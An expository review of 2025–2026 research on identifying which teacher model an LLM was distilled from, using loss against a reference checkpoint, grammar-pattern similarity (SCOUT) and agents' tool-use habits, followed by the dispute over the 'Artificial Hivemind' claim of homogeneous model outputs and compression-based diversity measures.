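Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found it "highly challenging" to identify a teacher from the student alone. They trained 24 students, one for each combination of four small base models, three teachers and two sets of maths prompts, and kept the 19 that outscored their base models on maths tests. Each method had to pick a student's teacher from four candidates: the three actual teachers and Gemma 3 27B, which had taught none of the students.

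A student model's loss on each candidate teacher's text is a poor guide to which candidate taught it. Loss is the average surprisal per token, so it is low when the model assigns the text a high probability. Ranking candidates by the student's loss identified the teachers of only 2 of the 19 students, fewer than the four or five expected from random choice, partly because some candidates write text that is easy for any model to predict. Comparing the meaning of the answers identified the teachers of eight students, but seven of those were students of Llama 3.3 70B.

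Rawat and colleagues therefore measured how far the student's loss had fallen since an earlier checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. They call this checkpoint the reference:

score = reference model's loss − student's loss

The candidate with the highest score wins. In this invented example, R1 is the true teacher:

| | Loss on R1's text | Loss on Llama's text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.20 | 0.50 |
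| After distillation from R1 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| After further training | 0.68 | 0.42 |

The final model has a lower loss on Llama's text than on R1's, so loss alone suggests that Llama was the teacher. Compared with the base model, however, its loss is 0.52 lower on R1's text and only 0.08 lower on Llama's, which suggests R1. If the auditor mistakenly uses the distilled model as the reference, the drops are 0.02 for R1 and 0.03 for Llama, and the score suggests Llama again. This happens because the distilled model had already learned from R1.

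With the right reference, the method identified the teacher of each of the 19 students, even when the test prompts asked for code instead of maths. In a separate trial with one base model, 32 training examples from a teacher were enough for the method to identify it. The method also picked R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of all six of DeepSeek's distilled models and of s1.1-32B, which another group had trained on R1's text.

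These successes depend on seeing the teacher's reasoning. R1 reasons at length before it answers, and on one set of maths prompts its final answers made up only about 6% of its words. When Rawat and colleagues kept the answers and hid the reasoning, the method didn't identify R1 for any of the seven models. This seriously limits the method's use in disputes about closed models, because some, such as OpenAI's o1, show users only a summary of their reasoning.

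The result also depends on the reference model. For an instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 model taught by GPT-OSS-120B, the method identified the right teacher when the reference was an older instruction-tuned Llama, but the wrong one when it was Llama 3.2 without instruction tuning. Unusual instructions to the teacher also caused errors. When Rawat and colleagues had Llama write its answers in a special format, the method identified the teacher of only two of four students. This rose to three when they showed the candidate teachers a few of the student's answers beforehand.

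### SCOUT: comparing habits of grammar

An outside auditor may have no earlier checkpoint and no access to a model's token probabilities. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, a method that needs only the text that the student and candidate teachers produce now.

SCOUT compares grammar instead of words. It replaces every word in the first 2,000 characters of each response with a part-of-speech tag, such as noun or verb, and leaves punctuation and formatting symbols in place. "Let me check" becomes verb, pronoun, verb. SCOUT then counts every run of three, four or five tags. The counts pick up habits such as Qwen3-8B's frequent use of "let me", Llama 3.3 70B's numbered step headings and GPT-OSS-120B's tendency to leave out subjects and articles.

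SCOUT averages each candidate's counts over all the prompts to make a profile. It drops the 15% of patterns whose frequency varies least between candidates, relative to the average frequency, because they don't help to tell candidates apart.

For each prompt, it then measures how far the student's counts are from each candidate's profile:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

The distance is 0 if the patterns occur in the same proportions and 1 if the two have no patterns in common. Choosing the candidate at the smallest distance would favour any candidate whose style is close to everybody's. SCOUT therefore checks how close the other candidates come to the same profile:

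score = (student's distance − other candidates' average distance) / spread of the other candidates' distances

SCOUT calculates the average separately for each prompt, because all models write alike on some prompts. The spread is the standard deviation over all prompts and all the other candidates. SCOUT then averages the scores over the prompts and picks the candidate with the lowest average.

Suppose the pool has ten candidates, including the three below. A is the true teacher, and B has a plain style that resembles everyone's.

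| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's distance | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Other candidates' average distance | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Difference | −0.20 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Spread | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Score | −2.0 | −0.6 | −0.25 |

SCOUT picks A as the teacher because the student is much closer to A than the other candidates are. The student is closest to B by raw distance, but it is hardly closer to B than the other candidates are.

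This correction can't remove a resemblance specific to one student and one candidate. For example, the two may be close only because they share a base model, and the other candidates' distances won't show that.

### Twelve descendants of R1

Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on models that had changed since their distillation. They collected twelve public models that other groups had made from two of DeepSeek's students, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B. Ten had gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, without being trained on any more of R1's text. The other two had been trained on more of it. The test also included the two students and the two Qwen2.5-Math models that DeepSeek had started from.

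Each method chose among ten candidate teachers, including R1, Claude and OpenAI models, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. The prompts came in four sets of 200, two of maths problems (OpenMathInstruct and s1) and two of everyday requests (OASST1 and Dolly). The table shows how many of the twelve descendants each method traced to R1.

| Method | OpenMathInstruct | s1 | OASST1 | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
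| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| SCOUT's raw distance, without the correction | 12 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| PoS Templates, a classifier trained on grammar patterns | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 as a judge of style | 12 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Solar Pro 4 as a judge of style | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Fall in loss since the Qwen base | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Fall in loss since the distilled model | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

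SCOUT also traced both distilled parents to R1 on every set and assigned neither base model to R1. Subtracting the other candidates' average distance already got all twelve right, so dividing by the spread did not change these totals.

The result qualifies the finding by Rawat and colleagues that a student's text is not enough to identify its teacher. They had tried loss and direct similarity, which have no baseline. SCOUT gets its baseline from the other candidates, and on these twelve models that worked at least as well as using an earlier checkpoint.

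The twelve successes are not fully independent, because all the models descend from two students of one teacher. A method that tended to choose R1 for any Qwen model trained to reason would also score 12 out of 12. SCOUT did not choose R1 for either of the two base models, but this is weak evidence against such a bias, since random choice among ten candidates would avoid R1 for both 81% of the time. SCOUT's choice of R1 over QwQ is more reassuring, because QwQ comes from the developer of the students' base models.

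*Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) reports similar evidence from another method, ATLAS, which attributed two students of GPT models to GPT, even though one had started from Qwen3-8B and the other from Llama 3.1 8B. A teacher's style can therefore outweigh that of the base model.

Jang and colleagues also followed 13 public models, which had five teachers between them, through their training. Distillation moved every model's grammar towards its teacher's, relative to the rest of the pool, and later preference training and reinforcement learning never fully reversed the shift. This suggests that the signature isn't specific to R1. But measuring the shift required an earlier checkpoint and the teacher's name, so these results don't show whether SCOUT would have picked the right teacher from the final model's text alone.

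The conversation results also depend on how many patterns SCOUT drops. At 10% or 15%, it traced all twelve models to R1 on both conversation sets. On OASST1, it traced only one model when it dropped no patterns, and only one at 25%. On Dolly, it traced three with no patterns dropped and all twelve at 25%. On maths prompts, it traced all twelve at every setting. Jang and colleagues used 15% throughout and found that the 10% to 15% range also worked best on students they trained themselves. However, an auditor examining an undocumented model could not check that the setting was right.

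### Why the loss method failed on conversation

On maths prompts, the fall in loss relative to the Qwen base reflects what distillation taught the students, which was largely to reason like R1. If the distilled model is the reference instead, only the effects of later training remain, as in the invented example, and the number of correct answers falls to three.

Jang and colleagues don't explain why the right reference failed on conversation prompts. R1's replies to everyday requests may have contained less of the reasoning that the method relies on. Another possible cause is that the students started from specialised maths models. Almost any further training might make such a model better at predicting ordinary chat, which would lower its loss on every candidate's text and could favour another candidate.

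The method can work on conversation data. When Jang and colleagues trained 19 students directly on conversations, it detected the teacher of 13, compared with 11 of 19 for students trained on maths. The twelve descendants also still showed evidence of R1, which had the highest score on 36% of individual OASST1 prompts and 44% of Dolly prompts, well above the 10% expected by chance. But R1 usually no longer had the highest score once the method combined the scores from all the prompts. SCOUT's raw distance did badly on the same prompts, and comparing the candidates with one another fixed the problem. A similar correction might help the loss method, although nobody has reported trying one.

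### When the true teacher may be missing

In all the tests on the twelve descendants, the pool included R1 and the method had to choose a model from it. An auditor investigating a real suspect model can't be sure that the pool contains its teacher. Attribution under this condition is called open-set, and a method needs to be able to abstain.

SCOUT abstains when the gap between its two lowest scores is too small. In the invented example, the gap between A and B is 1.4. If A were missing and the other scores stayed the same, B would beat C by only 0.35, and SCOUT would abstain at a threshold of 1.0.

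Jang and colleagues tested this on two groups of 19 students, one trained on maths and one on conversation. They tested each student first with its teacher in the pool and then with the teacher removed. They set the threshold using students built on other base models.

| | Maths: teacher detected | Maths: false accusations | Conversation: teacher detected | Conversation: false accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
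| SCOUT | 18 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Fall in loss | 11 | 3 | 13 | 5 |
| PoS Templates | 14 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

A method makes a false accusation here if, after the teacher is removed from the candidates, it names another candidate on both sets of prompts. SCOUT still made no false accusations when the threshold was set using only students of other teachers, but the number of correct decisions it made on the separate sets of maths prompts fell from 74 out of 76 to 58.

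Rawat and colleagues had the same trouble with their threshold, which was 83% accurate for students on a new base model but 61% accurate for students of a new teacher. They suggest that signal strength depends more on the teacher than on the student. Teachers that show their reasoning, such as Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B, left strong signals in all their students, while the method detected Llama 3.3 70B as the teacher of only one student out of seven. A threshold that suits one kind of teacher may therefore miss students of the other kind or produce false accusations, which is a problem in practice because the auditor doesn't know the teacher.

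SCOUT made no false accusations when tested on a pool of only four candidates, all from different model families. In practice, a pool that lacks the true teacher may well include one of its close relatives. SCOUT might then name the relative, as TokenPrint did with base models. Jang and colleagues didn't test whether SCOUT would abstain on the twelve public descendants.

### Relatives of the teacher

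Related models among the candidates also make the true teacher harder to identify when it is present. Jang and colleagues tried to trace seven models to R1: the six that DeepSeek distilled from it, and s1.1-32B. With the original ten candidates, SCOUT got all seven right. When, for each model, they added the other six to the candidates, SCOUT picked R1 for only one of the seven. Raw distance, PoS Templates and both judges also got only one right.

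The extra candidates had all learned from R1, so a student could easily be closer to one of them than to R1. Choosing one of them would identify the right family, but it wouldn't show an auditor whether a developer had queried R1 or trained on text from one of R1's students, which may be the point in dispute. The loss method, using the original base models as references, still identified R1 for six of the seven. An earlier checkpoint therefore adds information that the model's current text lacks.

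Further work suggests that closely related models are hard to tell apart in general. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), a classifier had to distinguish versions of a model that differed in how strongly a small set of added weights was applied. It separated the adapted versions from the original model much more easily than it separated neighbouring versions from each other.

### When later training hides the teacher

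The twelve descendants kept R1's signature, but none of them had later been trained on another candidate teacher's answers. To test that case, Jang and colleagues trained 18 students a second time on 800 answers from a new teacher, with separate runs for each student's two alternative teachers. SCOUT identified the new teacher in 16 of the 36 runs after the first 40 answers and in all 36 after 200.

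A separate set of 18 runs tested whether SCOUT could still find the first teacher when the second was removed from the pool. After 2% of the second round, it found the first teacher in all 18 runs. By the end of the round it did so in only six, the number expected from random choice among the three remaining candidates. These students had learned from at most 1,000 of the first teacher's answers. A model distilled on far more text might keep the first teacher's signature for longer, but a developer who wanted to hide that teacher could also use far more text in the second round.

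Jang and colleagues prove a general limit on any method that sees only text. Suppose an auditor has to decide between two equally likely training histories:

highest possible accuracy = (1 + d) / 2

Here d measures how much the probabilities of the model's outputs differ between the two histories, from 0 if the probabilities are identical to 1 if the two histories have no possible outputs in common. If d is 0.2, no method can be right more than 60% of the time. If d is 0, the auditor can only guess, even if one history includes distillation and the other doesn't. Abstention therefore means only that the present text doesn't single out a candidate, and one of the candidates may still have supplied training text.

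### Applying the methods to undocumented models

Rawat and colleagues also tried their method on models whose developers haven't named a teacher. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024 and QwQ-32B in March 2025, and R1 came out between them. With the preview as the reference, R1 was clearly the top candidate for QwQ-32B's teacher. This is the method's most favourable setting, since the reference is a recent model from the same line and R1's reasoning is visible. The result is fairly good evidence that text resembling R1's entered the training, although that text could have come from models distilled from R1 or from the web.

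For R1 itself, they used DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller earlier model, as the reference, and o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. They also ran a test using unusual characters, which o1 and its successor o3 use more than most models do. They saved two versions of o1's text, one with these characters intact and one with each replaced by a code, then measured how much better the student did on the intact version. The advantage was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four students they had trained on o1's text, and at most 0.037 for models that had probably never learned from it. For R1 it was 0.937.

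R1's advantage is 13 times as large as that of o1's known students, so it is unlikely to measure training on o1 alone. The choice of reference model greatly affects the result. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figure was 0.83 with GPT-2 XL as the reference and 0.32 with GPT-OSS-20B. R1's figure may partly reflect other changes between two very different DeepSeek models. Rawat and colleagues call all these case studies preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

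### Similar habits in agents' use of tools

Agents are models that perform tasks by calling tools, such as a program that looks up a customer's order. Their choice of tools can also show traces of a teacher. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models from eight developers with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 150 customer-service tasks involving airlines, shops and phone companies.

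Any agent that cancels a flight must call the cancellation tool, so two agents both calling it isn't evidence of a shared origin. One agent may also look up the reservation first, which isn't necessary. Yang and colleagues count a tool as required for a task if every model that completed the task called it, and as optional if only some did. They then calculate the share of optional tools that two models either both used or both skipped. Including the required tools would have raised the scores of models from other developers by an average of 12.2 percentage points.

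They average this share with two other scores. One compares the order of calls, for example how often an agent checks its work after changing a record. The other compares how agents pass the result of one call to later ones. A language model separately rates the similarity of the agents' wording from 1 to 5.

| Model compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Optional tools | Order of calls | Reuse of results | Average | Wording |
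|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81.0% | 74.4% | 93.7% | 83.0% | 3.85 |
| Kimi K2 (thinking) | 82.6% | 70.8% | 94.7% | 82.7% | 3.65 |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.4% | 71.9% | 88.7% | 80.3% | 3.42 |
| Kimi K2 | 70.2% | 73.3% | 90.4% | 77.9% | 3.46 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 69.4% | 87.7% | 76.1% | 2.70 |

The thinking version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its use of optional tools slightly more often than Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 did. Yang and colleagues suggest that Kimi inherited Claude's habits. That would fit Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot collected millions of exchanges with Claude.

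But the lead over Opus is only 1.6 points, while the two versions of Kimi K2 differ by 12.4. The scores also depend on the sample of tasks. On a random 50, Opus 4.1 averaged 87.2% with Sonnet 4.5, about four points more than in the table. Kimi resembled Claude most on tasks that both completed, where they agreed on 66% of optional tools, compared with 20% for GPT-5 and Claude. On tasks that both models in a pair failed, Kimi agreed slightly more with GPT-5 (39%) than with Claude (36%).

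The high scores for reusing results mean little. This score is the cosine similarity between two sets of three numbers: the share of calls that use an earlier result, the length of the longest chain of such calls, and the share of reused results that feed several later calls. The chain length is usually much larger than the two shares, so it dominates the score. An agent with values of 0.5, 3 and 0.2 and another with 0.8, 2 and 0.5 would score 96% despite their different habits.

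Yang and colleagues also ran a test with a known teacher. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on 200 of Claude's task records and measured how its similarity to Claude changed, using R1, whose outputs were not used in the training, as a comparison.

| Measure | Change towards Claude | Change towards R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Optional tools | +0.05 | −0.17 |
| Order of calls | +0.08 | −0.14 |
| Reuse of results | +0.27 | +0.16 |
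| Average of the three | +0.13 | −0.05 |
| Wording (1–5) | +1.36 | +0.81 |

The average moved towards the teacher and away from R1, as it should. The student became more similar to both models in wording and in reusing results, probably in part because it had become a more competent agent. With one student, one teacher and one comparison model, the experiment is too small to show how often the method would be wrong.

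After training, the student's average similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, but 16 of the 18 models in the main comparison scored higher than 0.72, including several with no known connection to Claude. This is a reason not to infer distillation from a high score. In this case, the rise in similarity after training did indicate the teacher, but measuring a rise requires an earlier version of the model.

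## The dispute over the Artificial Hivemind result

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared models on requests with no single right answer, such as writing a metaphor or a motto, which leave more room to differ than customer-service tasks or maths problems. They found that each model largely repeats itself and that different models give very similar answers. They warned that such uniform text could narrow human thought over time. The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

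In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues reanalysed some of the original responses, which Jiang and colleagues had shared, and collected new ones. They concluded that the published evidence does not establish the effect, but they do not claim to have shown that the effect is absent.

### How the study measured similarity

Jiang and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They used GPT-4o to classify 37,426 short English requests, 26,070 of which it marked as having many possible good answers. Those 26,070 requests make up Infinity-Chat. The comparison between models used 100 of them, such as "Name one meaning of life."

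The prompts vary in how open-ended they are. Three people rated each of 100 prompts, and at least two of the three considered the prompt open-ended in 89 cases. In about 35% of the ratings, the rater estimated that there were more than 20 reasonable answers, but in 19% the estimate was fewer than three. One prompt is a request for a short summary about the Nissan R390, a racing car, so good answers to it have to share many facts.

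More than 70 models answered each prompt 50 times, with enough randomness that the wording varied. The main results cover 25 of them. A program from OpenAI then turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The study compared embeddings by cosine similarity:

similarity = sum of the products of matching numbers / (length of A × length of B)

The length of a list here is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. If embeddings had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (5, 0) would score 15 / 25 = 0.6. Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and lists at right angles score 0.

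Each cell of the similarity matrix is the average score between two models' answers to the same prompts. With 50 answers from each model, there are 2,500 pairs per prompt. The diagonal compares a model's answers with one another, so it is below 1 unless the model always gives the same answer.

### High scores within and between models

Jiang and colleagues averaged the similarity of each model's 50 answers to each prompt, and the average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with GPT-4o. By comparison, randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

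The paper's best-known example is the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time." Jiang and colleagues reduced the embeddings of 1,250 answers from 25 models to two numbers each and plotted them. They saw just two clusters, a large one of answers that compared time to a river and a smaller one of answers that compared it to a weaver.

Jiang and colleagues also checked whether more open prompts drew more varied answers. Across 42 models, average cosine similarity was 0.800 on prompts for which at least one rater saw more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.837 on the rest. They take this to suggest that more open prompts don't necessarily bring more diversity. But the size of the difference is hard to judge without knowing how much cosine similarity falls when two answers express different ideas.

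### How similar two different ideas look

Schaeffer and colleagues centre their criticism on the original study's baseline, which compares answers to different prompts. They reproduced it and found a median similarity of about 0.11, with only 0.05% of pairs above 0.8, the level that the original study treats as a sign of convergence. But a pair in this baseline might consist of a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about oxygen in the air. Any two sensible answers to the same prompt would look similar by comparison, because they share a topic and some vocabulary. The mismatched-probe null in TokenPrint has the same limitation.

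Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and time as a thief. They used answers from 43 of the original models. To identify different ideas, they clustered the answers' embeddings for 50 prompts and paired answers from different clusters. They also had Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of each answer for 15 prompts, using 100 answers per prompt.

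| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different labelled ideas | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt and model, any ideas (original study) | – | 81% | 61% |

Two answers with different ideas therefore typically score 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the least similar pair of models in the main results. Between 20% and 32% of different-idea pairs score above 0.8, so a score that high does not prove that two answers share an idea. The drop from 0.837 to 0.800 on more open prompts also looks less trivial, because scores for answers to the same prompt span a much narrower range than 0 to 1.

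Same-prompt pairs in the original study still exceed a similarity of 0.8 about two to three times as often as different-idea pairs. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the remaining convergence as real but smaller than the original baseline made it appear.

That ratio is only approximate. The 61% comes from a test in which Jiang and colleagues used min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, and compared each model only with itself. The different-idea pairs come from a pool of 43 models, so some of the gap may reflect the consistent style of a single model. Jiang and colleagues also call the 61% a share of response pairs, but their charts of repetition appear to count prompts by average similarity, which could give a different percentage. The ratio also concerns repetition within models, so it doesn't measure how much convergence remains between them.

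The new baseline is much better than the old one, but it can still be too low or too high. It can be too low because it excludes every pair of answers that shares an idea. Ten people writing independently would sometimes choose the same metaphor, so their answers would probably exceed it too. It can be too high because it comes from model-written text. If all the models describe rivers and thieves in the same polished style, that style raises the baseline, even though it is part of the uniformity that worried Jiang and colleagues. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to different prompts were hardly more similar when they came from the same model (0.111) than from different models (0.109). Style therefore adds almost nothing to the score when the topics differ, but it could still matter when they are the same.

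### One river and many small streams

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the claim about two clusters. They collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to. They also had it label 2,150 of the original answers. An answer can contain several metaphors, so the shares for each comparison add up to more than 100%.

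| Time compared to | New answers (15 models) | Original answers (43 models) |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 4.5% or less |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

In both sets that Schaeffer and colleagues examined, one metaphor dominates and many others appear occasionally. The weaver is not even the second most common, so the description fits neither set. However, the 43 models are not the 25 in the original plot, and the plotted answers could have contained more weavers.

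The plot was a poor basis for counting clusters because reducing embeddings to two numbers discards most of the differences between them. In the new data, the two numbers captured only 25% to 41% of the variation. Three clustering methods applied to fuller versions of the embeddings gave between 4 and 52 clusters per topic. On the original answers about time, they gave 4, 5 and more than 40. Counts that differ this much reflect the methods more than the number of ideas, but none of the main analyses found two clusters.

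This correction does little to make the models look more diverse. If 90.2% of answers mention a river, two answers drawn at random will both mention one about 81% of the time. Even in the new data, both would mention one about 65% of the time. Much of the variety in the new answers also comes from five models that often listed several metaphors instead of giving one. Among the 617 answers with a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river. Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute this concentration. Jiang and colleagues had acknowledged that the contrast between river and weaver might oversimplify creative expression and that embeddings might miss some of its variety.

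The choice of topic matters more for the general claim. Schaeffer and colleagues tried 11 other topics, including love, food and the Internet, and found that answers about time were among the least diverse. When the answers came from a single model, time was the least diverse of all 12 topics. Across the 12 topics, the most common idea accounted for about 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify, which is still a lot of repetition but far less than the river example suggests.

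For the 15 newer models, one model's answers to the same prompt had a high average similarity of 0.805, consistent with the original result. The two papers' embedding results therefore largely agree, and the dispute is mainly about what to compare them with.

### Asking for something less obvious

Jiang and colleagues argued that developers need to change how they train models, partly because min-p left most of the repetition in place. They also objected that sampling methods leave users responsible for choosing the right settings. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the failure of one sampling method doesn't rule out other remedies, and that no one had shown that min-p increases diversity. The original study also didn't test any change to training.

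They then tried five new wordings of the metaphor prompt. One told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another asked it to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. All five increased the spread of the embeddings. With the most effective wordings, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%.

However, the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the share of answers the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled. The researchers didn't measure the quality of the answers. The experiment weakens the case that only retraining can help, because a prompt reduced reliance on the most obvious idea. It doesn't establish that prompting can produce the range of ideas that a group of people would.

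Simply rephrasing a request is less effective. In the original study, answers to a prompt and to paraphrases of it had an average similarity of 0.781, compared with 0.821 for answers to the same prompt. Users seem to have to ask for originality to get it, and most people asking for a metaphor won't do so.

### What a human baseline would add

The warning about human creativity depends on the assumption that models write less varied text than the people they might replace. In a news article about the award, the University of Washington's Allen School (2026) suggests that ten people asked for a metaphor about time might give ten unique responses. Jiang and colleagues collected human ratings of the models' answers, but didn't ask people to answer the prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the river is one of the oldest and most common human metaphors for time, so models may be repeating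 a human habit.

A direct test would give the same prompts to a large group of people and compare pairs of people with pairs of models. If 80% of people also chose a river, the models' preference for it would fairly reflect human writing, but if only 20% did, the same model answers would mean the models were much narrower than people. The human answers would also provide a baseline for cosine similarity that includes the ideas people happen to share.

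The comparison would have to account for length and format. People might answer in a few words where a chatbot writes a paragraph, and such differences alone could make the embeddings of people's answers more varied. Comparing the shares of labelled ideas would avoid some of this problem. Researchers would also have to compare different people with different models, since 50 answers from one model are more like 50 attempts by one person than like the answers of 50 people.

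It is also hard to be sure that people wrote the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial with three prompts, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and didn't use them as a baseline. Answers collected before chatbots became common are more likely to have been written by people, but they exist only for questions asked at the time.

### Why similar meaning says little about lineage

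A human baseline could show that models are unusually uniform, but it couldn't show why. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may be similar because they share data or were trained on other models' text, but say the exact causes remain unclear. Common human phrases and similar ideas of what makes a good answer could also contribute.

Testing whether similarity scores indicate lineage requires comparing related models with unrelated ones. If every pair scores highly, a high score can't be used to tell whether two models are related. The full matrix in the original paper includes several pairs whose relationships are known, and these pairs show that the raw scores are a poor guide to lineage.

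The scores also depend on how consistent each model is. Qwen2.5-0.5B's answers had an average similarity of 0.677 with one another and 0.678 with those of Microsoft's much larger Phi-4. The small model's answers vary so much that they are as similar to an unrelated model's answers as they are to one another. The distance formula from DistDNA corrects for this variation. The last column below applies it to the published averages, where a smaller number means the models are closer.

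| Pair | Relationship | Average similarity | Corrected distance (squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B | Same developer and family | 0.816 | 0.062 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max | Different developers | 0.816 | 0.128 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus | Same developer | 0.758 | 0.255 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 | Different developers | 0.760 | 0.230 |
| Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Same base model | 0.750 | 0.117 |
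| Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B | Same developer, separate weights | 0.780 | 0.061 |
| Tulu 3 8B and GPT-4o (May 2024) | Different developers | 0.785 | 0.095 |

The two Llama models and the unrelated pair below them have the same raw score. The correction separates the two pairs, but the corrected scores still don't reliably reflect lineage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is still slightly closer to DeepSeek-V3 than to Claude 3 Opus. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both trained from the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, yet Tulu is closer to OLMo 2 7B and even to GPT-4o, so the matrix would mislead someone trying to identify Tulu's base model. Later training can evidently affect the content of a model's answers more than the weights it started from.

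Models remain partly distinguishable even when their ideas overlap. For each prompt, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar to one another. On average, these came from about eight models. The number would be one if each model wrote only like itself, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the choice of model made no difference. A test of lineage needs to isolate the part of the answers that distinguishes the models, as SCOUT does.

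Matches in exact wording can be more informative than similarity in meaning. When asked for a motto about success and wealth, Qwen-Max and Qwen-Plus both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Both models come from Alibaba, so a shared origin is plausible. But DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a phone case. A researcher would have to know how often unrelated models produce the same stock phrases for the same prompt before using such a match as evidence of lineage.

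## Whether models that write alike also fail alike

Jiang and colleagues measured how similar models' open-ended answers are, but not whether models with similar answers also make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou tested this with 38 models from 20 providers, or 703 pairs. They collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 prompts from Infinity-Chat, the prompt set used in the Artificial Hivemind study, and scored how differently each pair writes. They also gave the models ten benchmarks with fixed correct answers, including MMLU-Pro, the maths tests GSM8K and AIME, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. If the writing scores predict which pairs give the same wrong answers, someone could choose a varied panel of models without an answer key for the task.

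### Distance by compression

A file-compression program saves space by using patterns in a text. If two texts share patterns, the second takes up less space when the program compresses it together with the first. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi, in *Clustering by Compression*, turned this saving into a distance that works on any kind of file, and drew trees from it:

normalised compression distance = (size of both together − smaller size) / larger size

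If one answer compresses to 300 bytes, another to 400, and the two together to 520, the distance between them is (520 − 300) / 400 = 0.55. If the answers had no patterns in common, they would compress to 700 bytes together and the distance would be 1. Two identical answers would have a distance close to 0, because the second copy adds almost nothing to the compressed size.

The ideal distance would use the length of the shortest program that turns one text into the other, but nobody can compute that length in general. *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) explains that a real compressor can approximate this ideal, and that a better compressor should come closer to it, so the result depends on the compressor. Tieman and Markou mainly used PPMd, which predicts each byte (roughly, each character) from the bytes before it. For each prompt, they compared the two models' answers in order, first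 with first, second with second, and so on, and averaged the distances.

### The shuffling control

This raw distance also depends on how long the answers are and how often each character occurs in them. To estimate that part, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every answer at random, 20 times over. A shuffled answer has the same length and the same characters as the original, but no words or sentences. They measured the distances between shuffled answers in the same way, and for each prompt fitted a straight line that predicts the real distance from the shuffled one across all 703 pairs. They kept the part that the line does not explain:

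compression score = actual distance − distance predicted from the shuffled answers

The final score is the average over the 100 prompts. A positive score means that two models' answers are further apart than their lengths and characters predict, and a negative score means that they are closer. For example, a Granite model and a Hermes model had a raw distance of 0.675, almost the same as the 0.678 between GPT-5.6 and Grok. After the correction, the Granite and Hermes pair scored −0.047, and the GPT-5.6 and Grok pair scored +0.013.

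Tieman and Markou call the score "inferred generative-process diversity" because they want it to capture how models produce answers and not just what the answers mean. But the method measures less than the name implies. Shuffling bytes breaks up words as well as sentences, so shared vocabulary and stock phrases still affect the score. The score also correlates more strongly with differences in meaning than the raw distance does (rank correlation of 0.79 versus 0.66). Tieman and Markou acknowledge that outputs can't identify the process inside a model.

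### A chance rate from the other models

Models A and B from the opening section gave the same wrong answer on 72 of the 280 questions that at least one of them missed, or 26%. Tieman and Markou measured shared failure with this share, but they counted combinations of answers instead of questions. Each model answered every question five times, so a pair has up to 25 combinations per question. A mistake that a model makes only some of the time therefore counts in proportion to how often the model makes it.

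They compared the observed share with the share expected by chance:

expected share = chance that both are wrong if at least one is × chance that two wrong answers match

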